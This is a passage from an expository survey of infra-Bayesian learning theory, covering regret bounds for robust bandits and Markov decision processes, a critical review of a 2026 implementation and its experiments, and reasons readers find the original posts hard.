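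Suppose one hypothesis gives heads a probability of at least 0.8, another gives it at most 0.2, and their bettors have equal wealth. If we ignore the other bettors, the forecast for heads is 0.5, and its squared distance from each set is about 0.05. If the coin lands heads, the first bettor's wealth is multiplied by about 1.32 and the second's by about 0.68. Their total wealth is unchanged, and the forecast for the next toss rises to about 0.60.

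The true hypothesis's bettor tends to gain whenever the forecast lies outside its credal set. The environment may use any member of the set, but μ is the member closest to the forecast, and the proof shows that this makes every other member at least as favourable to the bettor. Each hypothesis's bettor starts with wealth 1/(2|𝓗|), where |𝓗| is the number of hypotheses, and can never own more than the total of 1. This gives

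β = ln(2|𝓗|/δ).

With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5 however long the agent plays. The same argument applied to the pessimistic bettor gives α = √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))), or about 5,400 for a million rounds. If the coefficient is cε for some constant c, the whole regret bound is about 7,600c + 7,400.

For an infinite class, the estimator also covers the class with finitely many models and slightly enlarges each model's credal sets, so that the true environment is consistent with at least one enlarged model. The classical proof has no counterpart to this use of imprecision. For a class with d parameters, β is typically of order d ln T.

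### Which classes are learnable

The lower bound is weaker than the upper bound. The table gives both bounds when the coefficient shrinks like ε^q, ignoring logarithmic factors and the estimation term.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | None |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The lower-bound proof needs two environments that look alike over all T rounds. Their histories differ by about ε√T, up to logarithms, and this must be much smaller than the coefficient. The proof therefore requires an ε well below 1/√T, whereas 1/√T is enough in the classical theory. Once q reaches 2/3, the lower bound no longer grows with T.

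The two bounds still settle the coarser question of whether a class is learnable. Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm has regret of order Tᵖ on every model in it, for a fixed p below 1. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and an estimator has α and β that grow more slowly than T raised to some power below 1, the class is learnable. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, it isn't. In this sense, the coefficient characterises power-law learnability. The definition is stricter than requiring average regret to vanish, since it excludes regret of order T/ln T, whose average does vanish.

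### Robust linear bandits

Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to the imprecise bandits of Kosoy's thesis, with finite but possibly very large sets of arms and outcomes. Their regret bound is of order

D_Z · (1/S + 1) · R · √(D_W · T),

up to logarithms. The thesis has D_Z², where D_Z is the dimension of the parameter space. One factor of √D_Z comes from the coefficient and the other from β. For ordinary linear bandits, this gives the best achievable dependence on the dimension.

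For the patient with three symptoms, the factor in front of √T falls from about 4,600 to about 540. By the same rough count, the bound becomes useful after about 290,000 months (24,000 years) instead of 21 million months, which is still too long to give the doctor a usable guarantee.

### Robust Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In a robust one, each state and action have a credal set, from which Murphy picks a distribution. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed the theory of these processes in 2005. If Murphy chooses separately for each state and action, an agent that knows the credal sets can find its best policy by working backwards from the last step:

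V_h(s) = max over a, min over μ in M(h, s, a), of E_μ[r + V_{h+1}(s′)].

This separate choice is another form of the rectangularity that Epstein and Schneider require for consistent updating.

Learning the credal sets from experience is harder. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a closely related problem, in which an agent plays a multi-step game against an opponent whose actions it can't see. The paper shows that competing with the best policy in hindsight can take exponentially many episodes. With 30 steps per episode, regret can grow linearly for about the first billion episodes. The paper therefore uses the value of the game as the benchmark and obtains a regret bound of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), for T episodes with H steps, S states and A actions.

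For robust Markov decision processes, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound of H√(S³AT). For each state, they keep only the best action and one inequality, a lower bound on the expected reward plus the value of the next state, and they allow the other actions to lead to anything. This weaker model is true whenever the original is, and it guarantees as much reward, so low regret on it implies low regret on the original. The thesis avoided inequalities because an agent might search a continuum of arms without finding the good one, but the search is manageable with finitely many states and actions.

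The two formulas can't be compared directly because Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, while Appel and Kosoy assume that Murphy can hold the expected remaining reward to at most 1. Dividing the older bound by H puts both on the same scale, and the newer bound is then smaller once T exceeds S⁷A. The table shows regret per episode for 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

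| Episodes | H√(S³AT) bound | Older bound, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 40 million | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 billion | 0.006 | 0.016 |

The older bound also becomes informative first. It falls below the trivial value of 1 per episode after about 40,000 episodes, and the newer one does so after about 400,000. Without the rescaling, the formulas would cross at 40 episodes, where both exceed the largest possible loss.

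Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, point out a second difference. Appel and Kosoy's benchmark lets the opponent respond to the agent's current action, whereas in the game of Tian and colleagues both players move at once. The order matters, as it did when the agent tossed a coin to guess a ball's colour. The toss guaranteed 1/2 if Murphy chose the colour before seeing the coin, and nothing if Murphy saw the coin first. In a repeated game of this kind, an agent that loses every round has regret of 1/2 per round on the benchmark for simultaneous moves and none on Appel and Kosoy's.

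Appel and Kosoy describe the older setting as a special case of their own, which is true of their general framework because a model's credal set can depend on the agent's whole randomised policy. But the bound of H√(S³AT) covers only processes in which Murphy moves second, so it doesn't improve on the older result for simultaneous moves.

### The open question of computing time

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. They ask whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T, with a factor polynomial in H, S and A. An earlier polynomial-time algorithm achieves √T regret if the agent sees the opponent's actions, but that assumption is unnatural when the opponent represents everything the model leaves unspecified.

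In later work on simultaneous games, *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* gives an algorithm that runs a separate bandit algorithm at each state and step, which takes little computation. Over K episodes, its regret is of order √(LK) if the opponent changes policy L times, and K^(2/3) in the worst case. With 10 changes in a million episodes, these rates come to about 3,200 and 10,000, ignoring other factors.

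Such algorithms react slowly when the opponent changes. Suppose a state pays 1 in the first 990,000 of a million rounds and 0 in the last 10,000. Its running average never falls below 0.99, so decisions at earlier steps treat the state as valuable through the last round. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this slow reaction can force regret of order K^(2/3) on one such algorithm. The paper then gives an algorithm with regret H^(3/2)S√(AK) against any opponent, which keeps a large collection of candidate tables of state values and learns which to trust. With 10 states, 10 steps and 1,000 episodes, the collection may contain 10⁴⁰ tables. This paper too leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √K regret.

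Most research on robust reinforcement learning has a different aim, which is to train an agent in a simulator so that it still performs well in a slightly different real environment. The credal sets are balls around the simulator's distributions, and the training data come from their centres. The regret bounds can then be of order √K, but their other factors depend heavily on how one measures the size of a ball. In *ORVIT* (2025), the bound for balls defined by Kullback-Leibler divergence contains a factor of exp(H²), which is about 10⁴³ for 10 steps. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) gives a bound for the same kind of ball without an explicit exponential factor, but this bound depends on further constants of the problem. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) covers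 problems with a linear structure, where the number of features replaces the number of states.

These results require a simulator that is accurate to within a known radius. Appel and Kosoy want the agent to learn directly from an environment that no simulator matches. They cite only one earlier paper, by Lim, Xu and Mannor, in which the agent learns from the robust process itself. In that paper, each credal set is either a single distribution or a set known in advance.

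### Ambiguous online learning

Credal sets also appear in learning problems without actions. In the credal learning theory of Caprio and co-authors (2024), a learner infers a credal set from several training sets that may come from different distributions, and the theory bounds a predictor's error over the credal set. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy uses sets of labels instead, without probabilities.

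In each round the learner sees an instance x, predicts a set of labels, and then sees one label y. A hypothesis h assigns a set h(x) of allowed labels to each instance. For example, the laws of physics restrict where a car can be a second from now, but the driver chooses among the possibilities. A prediction is correct if it contains y and contains no label that the true hypothesis forbids, so the learner can't succeed by always predicting every label.

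Suppose there are infinitely many numbered machines. Exactly one always works, and each of the others may work or fail on any occasion. When a machine comes up, the learner can predict either "works" or "works or fails". If it predicts "works" and the machine fails, it has made a mistake but has ruled that machine out as the reliable one. If it predicts "works or fails" for the reliable machine, it has also made a mistake, but nothing it observes reveals this.

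Always predicting "works" for machines that haven't yet failed could be wrong in every round, because a new machine could fail each time. Always predicting "works or fails" could also be wrong in every round, if only the reliable machine comes up. The learner can instead predict "works or fails" the first √N times it sees a machine, where N is the number of rounds, and "works" after that unless the machine has failed. It then makes at most √N mistakes on the reliable machine. Each mistake on another machine comes after that machine has already appeared √N times, so there are at most √N of these too. Over 10,000 rounds the learner makes at most 200 mistakes, and an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least 100.

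Kosoy proves that, when the number of labels is finite, every hypothesis class has one of three mistake rates:

- Constant. With only 1,000 machines, predicting "works" until a machine fails leads to at most 999 mistakes, however many rounds there are.
- √N, up to logarithmic factors, as with infinitely many machines.
- N. If every assignment of single labels to infinitely many instances is a hypothesis, past labels say nothing about a new instance, and the learner can be wrong every time.

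Classical online learning, where every hypothesis gives a single label, has only the first and last rates. It is also easier for finite classes. An adversary can force at most 9 mistakes with 1,000 classical hypotheses, because each mistake can eliminate at least half of the remaining hypotheses, but it can force 999 with 1,000 machines.

The middle rate also occurs in apple tasting, an older problem in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Kosoy shows how to translate any apple-tasting class into an ambiguous class with the same best mistake bound for deterministic learners. Predicting "works" for a machine corresponds to biting the apple, and predicting "works or fails" corresponds to leaving it alone.

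All three rates assume that some hypothesis in the class allows every label the learner sees. Kosoy's first attempts to relax this assumption suggest that the classical methods don't carry over. She also leaves open the version in which each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over labels.

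## A 2026 implementation and its experiments

Work on infra-Bayesianism was almost entirely theoretical until May 2026, when a team of thirteen released *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, along with its code. The team calls its agent the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. The project was part of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a part-time, remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three months (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *SPAR Spring 2026*). Paul Rapoport, a geometric group theorist by training, mentored the other twelve members, who share first authorship.

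### How the agent stores and uses its beliefs

The agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of its extremal minimal points, the a-measures that can give the worst-case value. The program builds every belief from single a-measures by taking probabilistic and Knightian mixtures. The mixtures can be nested, so an agent can have a prior over which arm is better but no prior over whether the arms are dangerous.

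Each a-measure contains a probability distribution over infinite histories, which no program can write out in full. The team therefore gives each type of problem a "world model" that compresses these distributions. In a Bernoulli bandit, each arm yields a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, so the order of past rewards doesn't matter. The program records only how often the agent pulled each arm and how often that arm yielded 1. Suppose an arm's probability of yielding 1 is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal prior probability, and it has yielded 1 in four of five pulls. The probability of this record is proportional to 0.3⁴ × 0.7 if the arm's probability is 0.3, and to 0.7⁴ × 0.3 if it is 0.7. The odds are about 12.7 to 1 in favour of 0.7, and the next pull yields 1 with probability 0.67.

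At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It computes the lower expectation of each policy on a fixed list of candidates.
2. It selects the policy with the highest lower expectation and draws an action from it.
3. It passes both the policy and the action to the environment, which returns an observation.
4. It updates every stored a-measure and normalises the result.

The implementation passes the policy to the environment so that a simulated predictor can read it. Unlike in the 2020 theory, candidate policies may choose actions at random. The team handles these policies by dividing the range of action probabilities into a grid.

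### Agreement with a Bayesian agent

An infra-Bayesian agent with a single a-measure has no worst case to choose, so it should act exactly like a Bayesian agent. The team checked this by running both agents on four two-armed Bernoulli bandits. The second arm was better in all four, by different margins. Both agents had the same finite grid of possible reward probabilities and the same uniform prior over it. With the same random seeds, their regret and choice probabilities were identical.

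The mathematics guarantees this agreement, so the experiment tests the code. It would have exposed an error in the normalisation step, for example, but it provides no evidence that infra-Bayesian agents do better than Bayesian ones.

### The interval bandit

The next problem also has two arms that pay 1 or 0, but an unknown mechanism resets each arm's probability of paying 1 before each pull. The first arm's probability always lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The mechanism may be an adversary, so past rewards may not predict future ones.

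The infra-Bayesian agent treats every pair of probabilities in these ranges as possible. The worst pair is (0.3, 0.4) whatever the agent does, so it always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4 a round. Its regret is largest when the true pair is (0.7, 0.4), where it loses 0.3 a round by not pulling the first arm.

Each Bayesian agent in this comparison is certain of one corner of the allowed region. Three of the four corners favour the second arm, so only the agent certain of (0.7, 0.4) pulls the first. If the true pair is (0.3, 0.8), that agent loses 0.5 a round. The team compares this 0.5 with the infra-Bayesian agent's 0.3 when it claims that the infra-Bayesian agent has lower worst-case regret.

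A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would expect 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, so it would pull the second arm every time and have the same regret as the infra-Bayesian agent. The team acknowledges this and says the experiment shows only that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals don't supply. This claim is correct but much weaker than the one in the title.

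The maximin choice doesn't minimise worst-case regret either. Suppose an agent pulls the first arm with probability 3/8 in every round, and the mechanism can't foresee the draw. The agent's expected regret per round is 5/8 × 0.3 = 0.1875 at (0.7, 0.4) and 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875 at (0.3, 0.8), and no other pair gives a higher regret. But its guaranteed reward is only 0.3625 per round, so a maximin agent prefers to pull the second arm every time.

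The comparison also omits the classical algorithms for adversarial bandits. Over N rounds, such an algorithm's total reward falls short of the better single arm's total by at most order √N. The second arm guarantees 0.4 a round, so in the long run the algorithm averages at least about 0.4 too. If the first arm keeps giving a reward with probability 0.7, the algorithm learns to pull it and averages close to 0.7, while the infra-Bayesian agent never switches to it. The team defends this by arguing that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward, but an adversarial bandit algorithm already limits the resulting loss.

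The agent's regret depends on the benchmark. It can grow by 0.3 a round forever when measured against the better arm. The benchmark in Kosoy's thesis is the best guaranteed reward, and the agent has no regret against it from the first round because it starts with the correct hypothesis.

### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

In the team's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box always holds $1. The opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. One-boxing therefore pays $10 or $0, and two-boxing pays $11 or $1.

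The agent's policy is to one-box with some probability p. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

(2α − 1)p + (1 − α).

At α = 1 this is p itself, and at α = 0.5 it is 1/2 for every policy. The agent gets $10 whenever the prediction is one-boxing and an extra $1 whenever it two-boxes, so its expected payoff is

10[(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

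The coefficient of p is zero at α = 11/20 = 0.55, where every policy earns $5.50. The best policy is always to one-box if the predictor is more accurate than this, earning 10α, and always to two-box if it is less accurate, earning 11 − 10α. With α = 0.9, one-boxing earns $9 and two-boxing earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold would be an accuracy of 0.5005.

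Scoring whole policies matters here because an agent that learns a separate value for each action can end up with a worse policy. Suppose α = 0.9 and such an agent starts by one-boxing half the time. The predictor then expects one-boxing with probability 1/2 whichever action the agent draws, so one-boxing earns $5 on average and two-boxing $6. The agent shifts towards two-boxing, the predictor adjusts, and the agent ends up earning $2. The team cites a general result that agents of this kind can converge only to ratifiable policies, meaning policies whose actions still look best when the predictor expects that policy.

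The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this failure, but it has a large advantage because its world model already contains the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Its beliefs never change, and it doesn't need worst-case reasoning, because each policy has a single expected payoff when the accuracy is known. Any program that maximised the formula above would make the same choices. SPAR had advertised the project's goal as an agent that "converges to optimal policies on Newcomb-like problems". The agent the team built has an easier task, because it can compute the optimal policy before the first round.

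A causal decision theorist would two-box and earn less whenever α is above 0.55. The team notes that an evidential decision theorist would one-box, but argues that evidential decision theory misrepresents the causal structure and can fail in similar problems. XOR blackmail would have tested this well, because the two kinds of agent choose differently there. The team instead mentions, without giving figures, optimal results on a coordination game and on Death in Damascus, in which the agent must choose a city where a predictor doesn't expect to find it.

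### The trap bandit

The last experiment is the only one in which the infra-Bayesian agent learns while holding more than one a-measure. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these probabilities fully describe the arms. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm may cause a catastrophe with a reward of −1000.

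The reported regrets fit a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The trapped arm then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's. In a safe world, the worse arm's expected reward is 0.4 less than the better arm's.

All the agents start with equal probabilities for which arm is better. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability. Instead, it holds one a-measure for safe worlds and another for risky ones. Greedy agents take the action with the highest expected reward. Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and takes the best action under it. The table gives the results, with regret measured against an agent that knows the true world.

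| True worlds | Agent | Prior on risky | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
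| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% risky | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm, while the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls it about 63 times. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm out of 100. Choosing each arm by coin toss would have given a regret of only about 20. The agent does worse than chance because it learns which arm gives a reward more often and then avoids it.

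The title's claim therefore depends on the rows with a prior of 0.01, and this prior has to be very wrong to produce them. Suppose a Bayesian thinks the world is risky with probability r and, independently, that a given arm is the better one with probability w. Pulling that arm has an expected reward of

0.3 + w(0.4 − 10r).

If r is above 0.04, the agent prefers the arm that is less likely to be better. The infra-Bayesian agent does the same, because its worst case is r = 1. A Bayesian who thought there was a 5 per cent chance of a risky world would therefore have started out just as cautiously. A prior of 0.01 leads the agent into the trap, but that prior is a poor match for a setting where 99 worlds in 100 are risky.

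Still, a designer may have no good estimate of how common risky worlds are. Over 100 pulls, the infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 40 in a safe world, while an agent that wrongly assumes the world is safe can lose 960. This makes caution attractive when runs are short and the danger is severe.

The comparison reverses in longer runs. A catastrophe can only come from the trapped arm of a risky world, so after the first catastrophe the Bayesian agent always uses the other arm. On average, this takes 100 pulls of the trapped arm and results in a total regret of about 960. The infra-Bayesian agent never learns that a safe world is safe, because the arm it keeps pulling behaves the same way in both kinds of world. Its regret in a safe world grows by 0.4 per pull, so it passes 960 after about 2,400 pulls and keeps growing.

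This behaviour comes from putting the safe and risky worlds into one hypothesis. If they were separate hypotheses with a prior over them, a patient agent would find it worthwhile to test the better arm. But in this problem that agent would be an ordinary Bayesian, because each hypothesis would contain only one world.

### Problems with several steps

None of the four problems has states, so an action never changes what later actions can achieve, and the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. The experiments barely test the offsets that distinguish an infradistribution from a credal set. The team also didn't compare its update rule with conditioning each distribution separately. Ellsberg's three-colour urn would be a small test of this difference, because the two rules can lead to different bets.

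The team describes its regret bounds as linear but better than those of classical reinforcement learning. Its evidence is simulations and the ranges of regret in the interval bandit, not a general theorem. For a class of imprecise bandits, Kosoy proved that her IUCB algorithm has a regret bound of order √N against the best guaranteed reward. Implementing IUCB would test whether an infra-Bayesian agent can learn a credal set it isn't given at the start.

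The code handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. The team leaves open how to extend it to continuous states or to combine it with function approximation, such as neural networks, which large problems usually require. It reports that some follow-up work has begun and names multi-step decisions as a priority. No replication or independent implementation appears to have been published by early October 2026.

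## Why the papers are reported as hard to read

Readers and authors agree that the posts on infra-Bayesianism are hard to get through. This may be part of the reason the first implementation appeared nearly six years after the first posts.

Diffractor and Vanessa warned from the start, in August 2020, of a "math textbook issue", meaning that each new concept depends on several others and nobody can take in the sequence in one sitting. In their first technical post, they added that the proof sections are hard. They have since put a note at the top of the introduction advising newcomers to start elsewhere, because the sequence uses obsolete notation and isn't optimised for teaching.

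Adam Shimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, found the posts "really dense" and very similar to a textbook in approach. He thought the authors were good at giving intuitions. He attributed the difficulty to the complexity of the theory and to its links to earlier research, which the posts mention only briefly or leave implicit. He switched back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages to follow the general case and still struggled.

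In March 2022, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to re-explain the theory. He had talked to several people who "bounced off" the posts, and he was tempted to call the experience near-universal. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and returned to his notes more than once, but still couldn't apply the ideas confidently in his own work. One commenter, a mathematician, had also bounced off, and another had given up after four posts, still not knowing how to put into words what an inframeasure was.

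*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) mentions remarks that the posts are "quite a formidable body of work to chew through". In 2023 a mathematician who had studied the theory for over three months with Kosoy as his mentor wrote that he was nowhere near understanding it in detail. He also reported that Kosoy had said only three people in the world fully understood the sequence.

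These are all individual accounts. Demski's "near-universal" is an impression from conversations, and none of these writers cites a survey or a test of what readers understood. People who reply to a post about giving up on the papers are also more likely than other readers to have given up on them.

Some readers managed well with *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*. One comment on it links to a complete set of solutions, and another works through most of the sheet. But the exercises supply definitions, commentary and proof sketches, so this doesn't show that the 2020 posts were manageable. *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, an undated 28-page re-explanation, requires only simple decision theory, basic topology and linear algebra, and a little measure theory, but it also lists the notation, the philosophy and the density of the mathematics as obstacles in the original posts.

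### Several courses in one definition

To read the definition of an infradistribution, one needs parts of several university courses.

| Part of the definition | What the reader has to know | Usual course |
|---|---|---|
| Sa-measures | Signed measures, and how to split one into a positive and a negative part | Measure theory |
| Closed | The weak topology on signed measures | Topology and functional analysis |
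| Convex and upper-complete | Convex sets and cones | Convex analysis |
| Minimal points | Partial orders, and Zorn's lemma for the original existence proof | Set theory |
| Uniformly continuous | Distances between functions | Real analysis |

Demski's advertisement lists much the same requirements, with reinforcement learning theory as a bonus. But a reader also needs some of that theory to see what the definition has to do with agents.

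Shimi points out that most of these requirements disappear when there are finitely many outcomes. With two outcomes, an a-measure is three numbers, (m₀, m₁, b), and its value for a reward (f₀, f₁) is the dot product with (f₀, f₁, 1). For example, the a-measure (0, 1/2, 1/2) gives the reward (0.4, 0.6) the value 0 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Anyone who knows what a dot product is can follow this, but the first technical post starts with arbitrary compact metric spaces.

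The posts also move to the general case early. The introduction begins with sets of probability distributions but replaces them with sets of sa-measures by the end. One reader asked why the theory needs sa-measures, since it later requires the minimal points to be a-measures. Appel answered that they give a clean way to add every pair that Murphy would never use. Diffractor and Vanessa compare them to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results. A newcomer therefore has to learn about negative measures before seeing what they are for. The simplest case, a credal set, got the name "crisp infradistribution" only in a later post.

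The posts' history helps explain this order. Appel had planned a short summary of Kosoy's scattered notes on what she then called incomplete models. The details didn't work out, Kosoy found a more general theory that included the earlier ideas, and the project grew over five months. Appel later said he could explain much of the material better from scratch, because he kept finding simpler ways to see it.

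### Changing names and conventions

Readers also have to keep track of terms that change between papers. The crisp infradistribution of the early posts is now called a credal set. Causal laws have largely replaced belief functions, but the terms aren't synonyms, because a causal law always comes from a set of environments and a belief function doesn't have to.

Kosoy has used three names for the bandit problems: stochastic linear affine bandits in a comment on Demski's advertisement, linear infra-Bayesian bandits in a 2024 forum post, and imprecise bandits in her thesis. In 2025 she and Appel announced a paper on the forum as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory", but its title is *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. The newer names make the work easier for specialists in bandits and robust learning to find, but someone searching for "infra-Bayesian" could miss it.

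The sign convention for signed measures in the 2020 posts can mislead readers. Textbooks usually write a signed measure as m⁺ − m⁻, where both parts are non-negative. The posts write it as m⁺ + m⁻, where m⁻ is the negative part with its sign, and require b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0 for an sa-measure. For example, the signed measure (2, −1) with b = 0 should not qualify, because it gives the reward (0, 1) a value of −1. In the posts' notation m⁻(1) = −1, so the pair fails the condition. A reader who assumed the textbook notation would take m⁻(1) to be 1 and wrongly accept the pair. Appel agreed in a comment that he should probably switch to the usual signs, but said that the proof pages were extremely slow to edit.

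The 2020 posts maximise reward, but some later texts minimise loss, which turns lower expectations into upper expectations and concave functions into convex ones. Offsets can also disappear. The a-measure (0, 1/2, 1/2) gives the reward (0.4, 0.6) a value of 0.8. If loss is 1 minus reward, the losses are (0.6, 0.4), and the measure alone gives an expected loss of 0 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The two results agree, since 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, but the offset of 1/2 now appears only as missing probability, because the measure sums to 1/2 instead of 1. A reader who doesn't notice the switch to loss may think the missing half is a mistake.

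### Results and examples in the comments

The 2020 posts keep their proofs on separate pages. This shortens the main text, but the text and proofs can become inconsistent, as in Gelb's post on credal sets, where they use different metrics. Shimi found that the post on decision theory describes a belief function's values as sets of a-measures without explicitly saying that, under certain conditions, these sets are the infradistributions from the previous post.

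Other results first appeared in comments. Kosoy reported regret bounds for her bandits in a footnote to a comment on Demski's advertisement, about two years before she published the full proofs in her thesis.

Worked numerical examples are also scattered. One reader couldn't see how the theory handles Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him on arrival. Appel replied with an example in which the prediction is right 99 per cent of the time. Surviving and paying is worth 0.4, surviving without paying 0.5, and dying 0. Planning to pay is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and planning not to pay is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

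He then added Nirvana, the reward for contradicting a prediction. Suppose the traveller plans to pay, but Murphy makes the driver predict that he won't. The traveller has a 1 per cent chance of rescue, and if rescued he pays and enters Nirvana. If Nirvana is worth 100, his expected reward under this prediction is 1, so Murphy prefers the correct prediction and the plan keeps its value of 0.396. If Nirvana is worth 1, his expected reward under the wrong prediction is only 0.01, so Murphy chooses it. Paying still beats not paying, but by so little that a small change to the problem could reverse the choice. This short calculation shows clearly why the size of the Nirvana reward matters, but it appears in a comment under a post about measure theory.

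One commenter on the advertisement suggested a text made up entirely of examples, and another wanted a slow explanation of a single problem, including the approaches that fail.

### What credal sets make easier

Credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, can help test how much of the difficulty comes from the subject and how much from the presentation. If every hypothesis uses only credal sets, the reader doesn't need signed measures, offsets, upper completion or minimal points. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy said that convex sets of distributions are enough for the basic intuition.

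A commenter on *Untangling Infrabayesianism* who knew some linear algebra but no measure theory came close to this version, despite having repeatedly failed to follow explanations of the theory. As the commenter understood it, the agent keeps a convex set of distributions, eliminates those that the evidence shows to be impossible, and judges each choice by its worst case under the rest. The commenter suspected that this was wrong but couldn't say why. The description is nearly right for a single hypothesis, but it gets the update wrong, because an agent that simply conditions the remaining distributions may abandon its plan, as in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. It also leaves out the prior over several such sets.

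Restricting the theory to credal sets mainly loses the consistent update rule, although an agent can still choose its whole policy in advance and follow it. In the interview, Kosoy gave the update rule as the reason for the more general objects. The restriction also rules out the later treatment of Newcomb's problem, which discards the probability of branches that contradict the prediction.

This loss has mattered little for learning theory so far. Kosoy's thesis and her 2025 paper with Appel prove their regret bounds for credal sets. In her comment on the advertisement, she said she didn't know how general infradistributions had to be. Her work on learning pointed to a class even narrower than credal sets, but cohomogeneous infradistributions seemed better for physicalism, her extension of the theory to agents that are part of the physical world.

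A reader who wanted the learning theory therefore didn't need to start with sa-measures, and much of that reader's difficulty came from the presentation. Some of the mathematics is still hard under the restriction. With infinite histories, proving that a best policy exists takes compactness and the weak topology, and the bandit bounds need a long geometric argument. Readers who want consistent updating also have to learn about offsets, however clear the explanation.

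### Difficulty or doubts about relevance

People may also stay away because they doubt that the theory is useful. Forum scores offer some evidence about why, although they count votes, not readers. Four of the authors' technical posts from 2020 and 2021 have between 22 and 41 points, while a video series for beginners has 140. On the same day in February 2023, the mathematician who had studied with Kosoy published a general critique, which has 109 points, and the more technical *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which has 9. These scores suggest that many people are interested in the theory but avoid the mathematics. But a critique may also attract votes from people who already agree with it.

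Some readers who valued the theory still found it hard. Demski thought it very promising but couldn't use it, and one reviewer named the sequence as a favourite among the 2020 work on the foundations of agency "without actually understanding it".

There is also good evidence that some people doubt the premises of the research. Shimi lists three assumptions behind Kosoy's work: that experiments alone can't guarantee that an AI is aligned, that the guarantees must come from a mathematical theory, and that the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning. He calls the second a major source of disagreement. Someone who rejects it has little reason to read the posts, even if they are clearly written.

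The 2023 critic had got past much of the difficulty but still advised newcomers to look elsewhere. He expected the first dangerous AI systems to be too far from any idealised agent for the theory to help. He argued that a better theory of rational choice wouldn't have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements. He also found very few proved results that improved on what was known about AIXI. Kosoy's thesis and her paper with Appel have since weakened his complaint about the lack of results, but they don't answer his objection that the theory won't help with the first dangerous systems.

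The mathematician who replied to Demski gave both reasons. They had become less excited about rigorous mathematical work on alignment, and said it was hard to tell whether infra-Bayesianism was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. When a text is hard, finding out whether the theory is relevant takes a lot of work, so even mild doubts can put people off.

The difficulty may attract some readers. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* calls engaging with Kosoy's work "a rite of passage" in AI safety, and adds that complexity is not in itself a mark of quality. The 2023 critique describes mathematicians who chose the theory because it was the most mathematical approach to alignment they could find. The critique's author had done the same and came to think it a poor way to pick a research topic.

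### Effects on checking and uptake

The difficulty has caused some visible problems. Demski mentions a post asking whether people had overlooked a major write-up that applied the theory to agents that learn about a world they are part of. Appel's exercises were slow to appear partly because he wanted feedback on how hard they were and few people were willing to work through them all.

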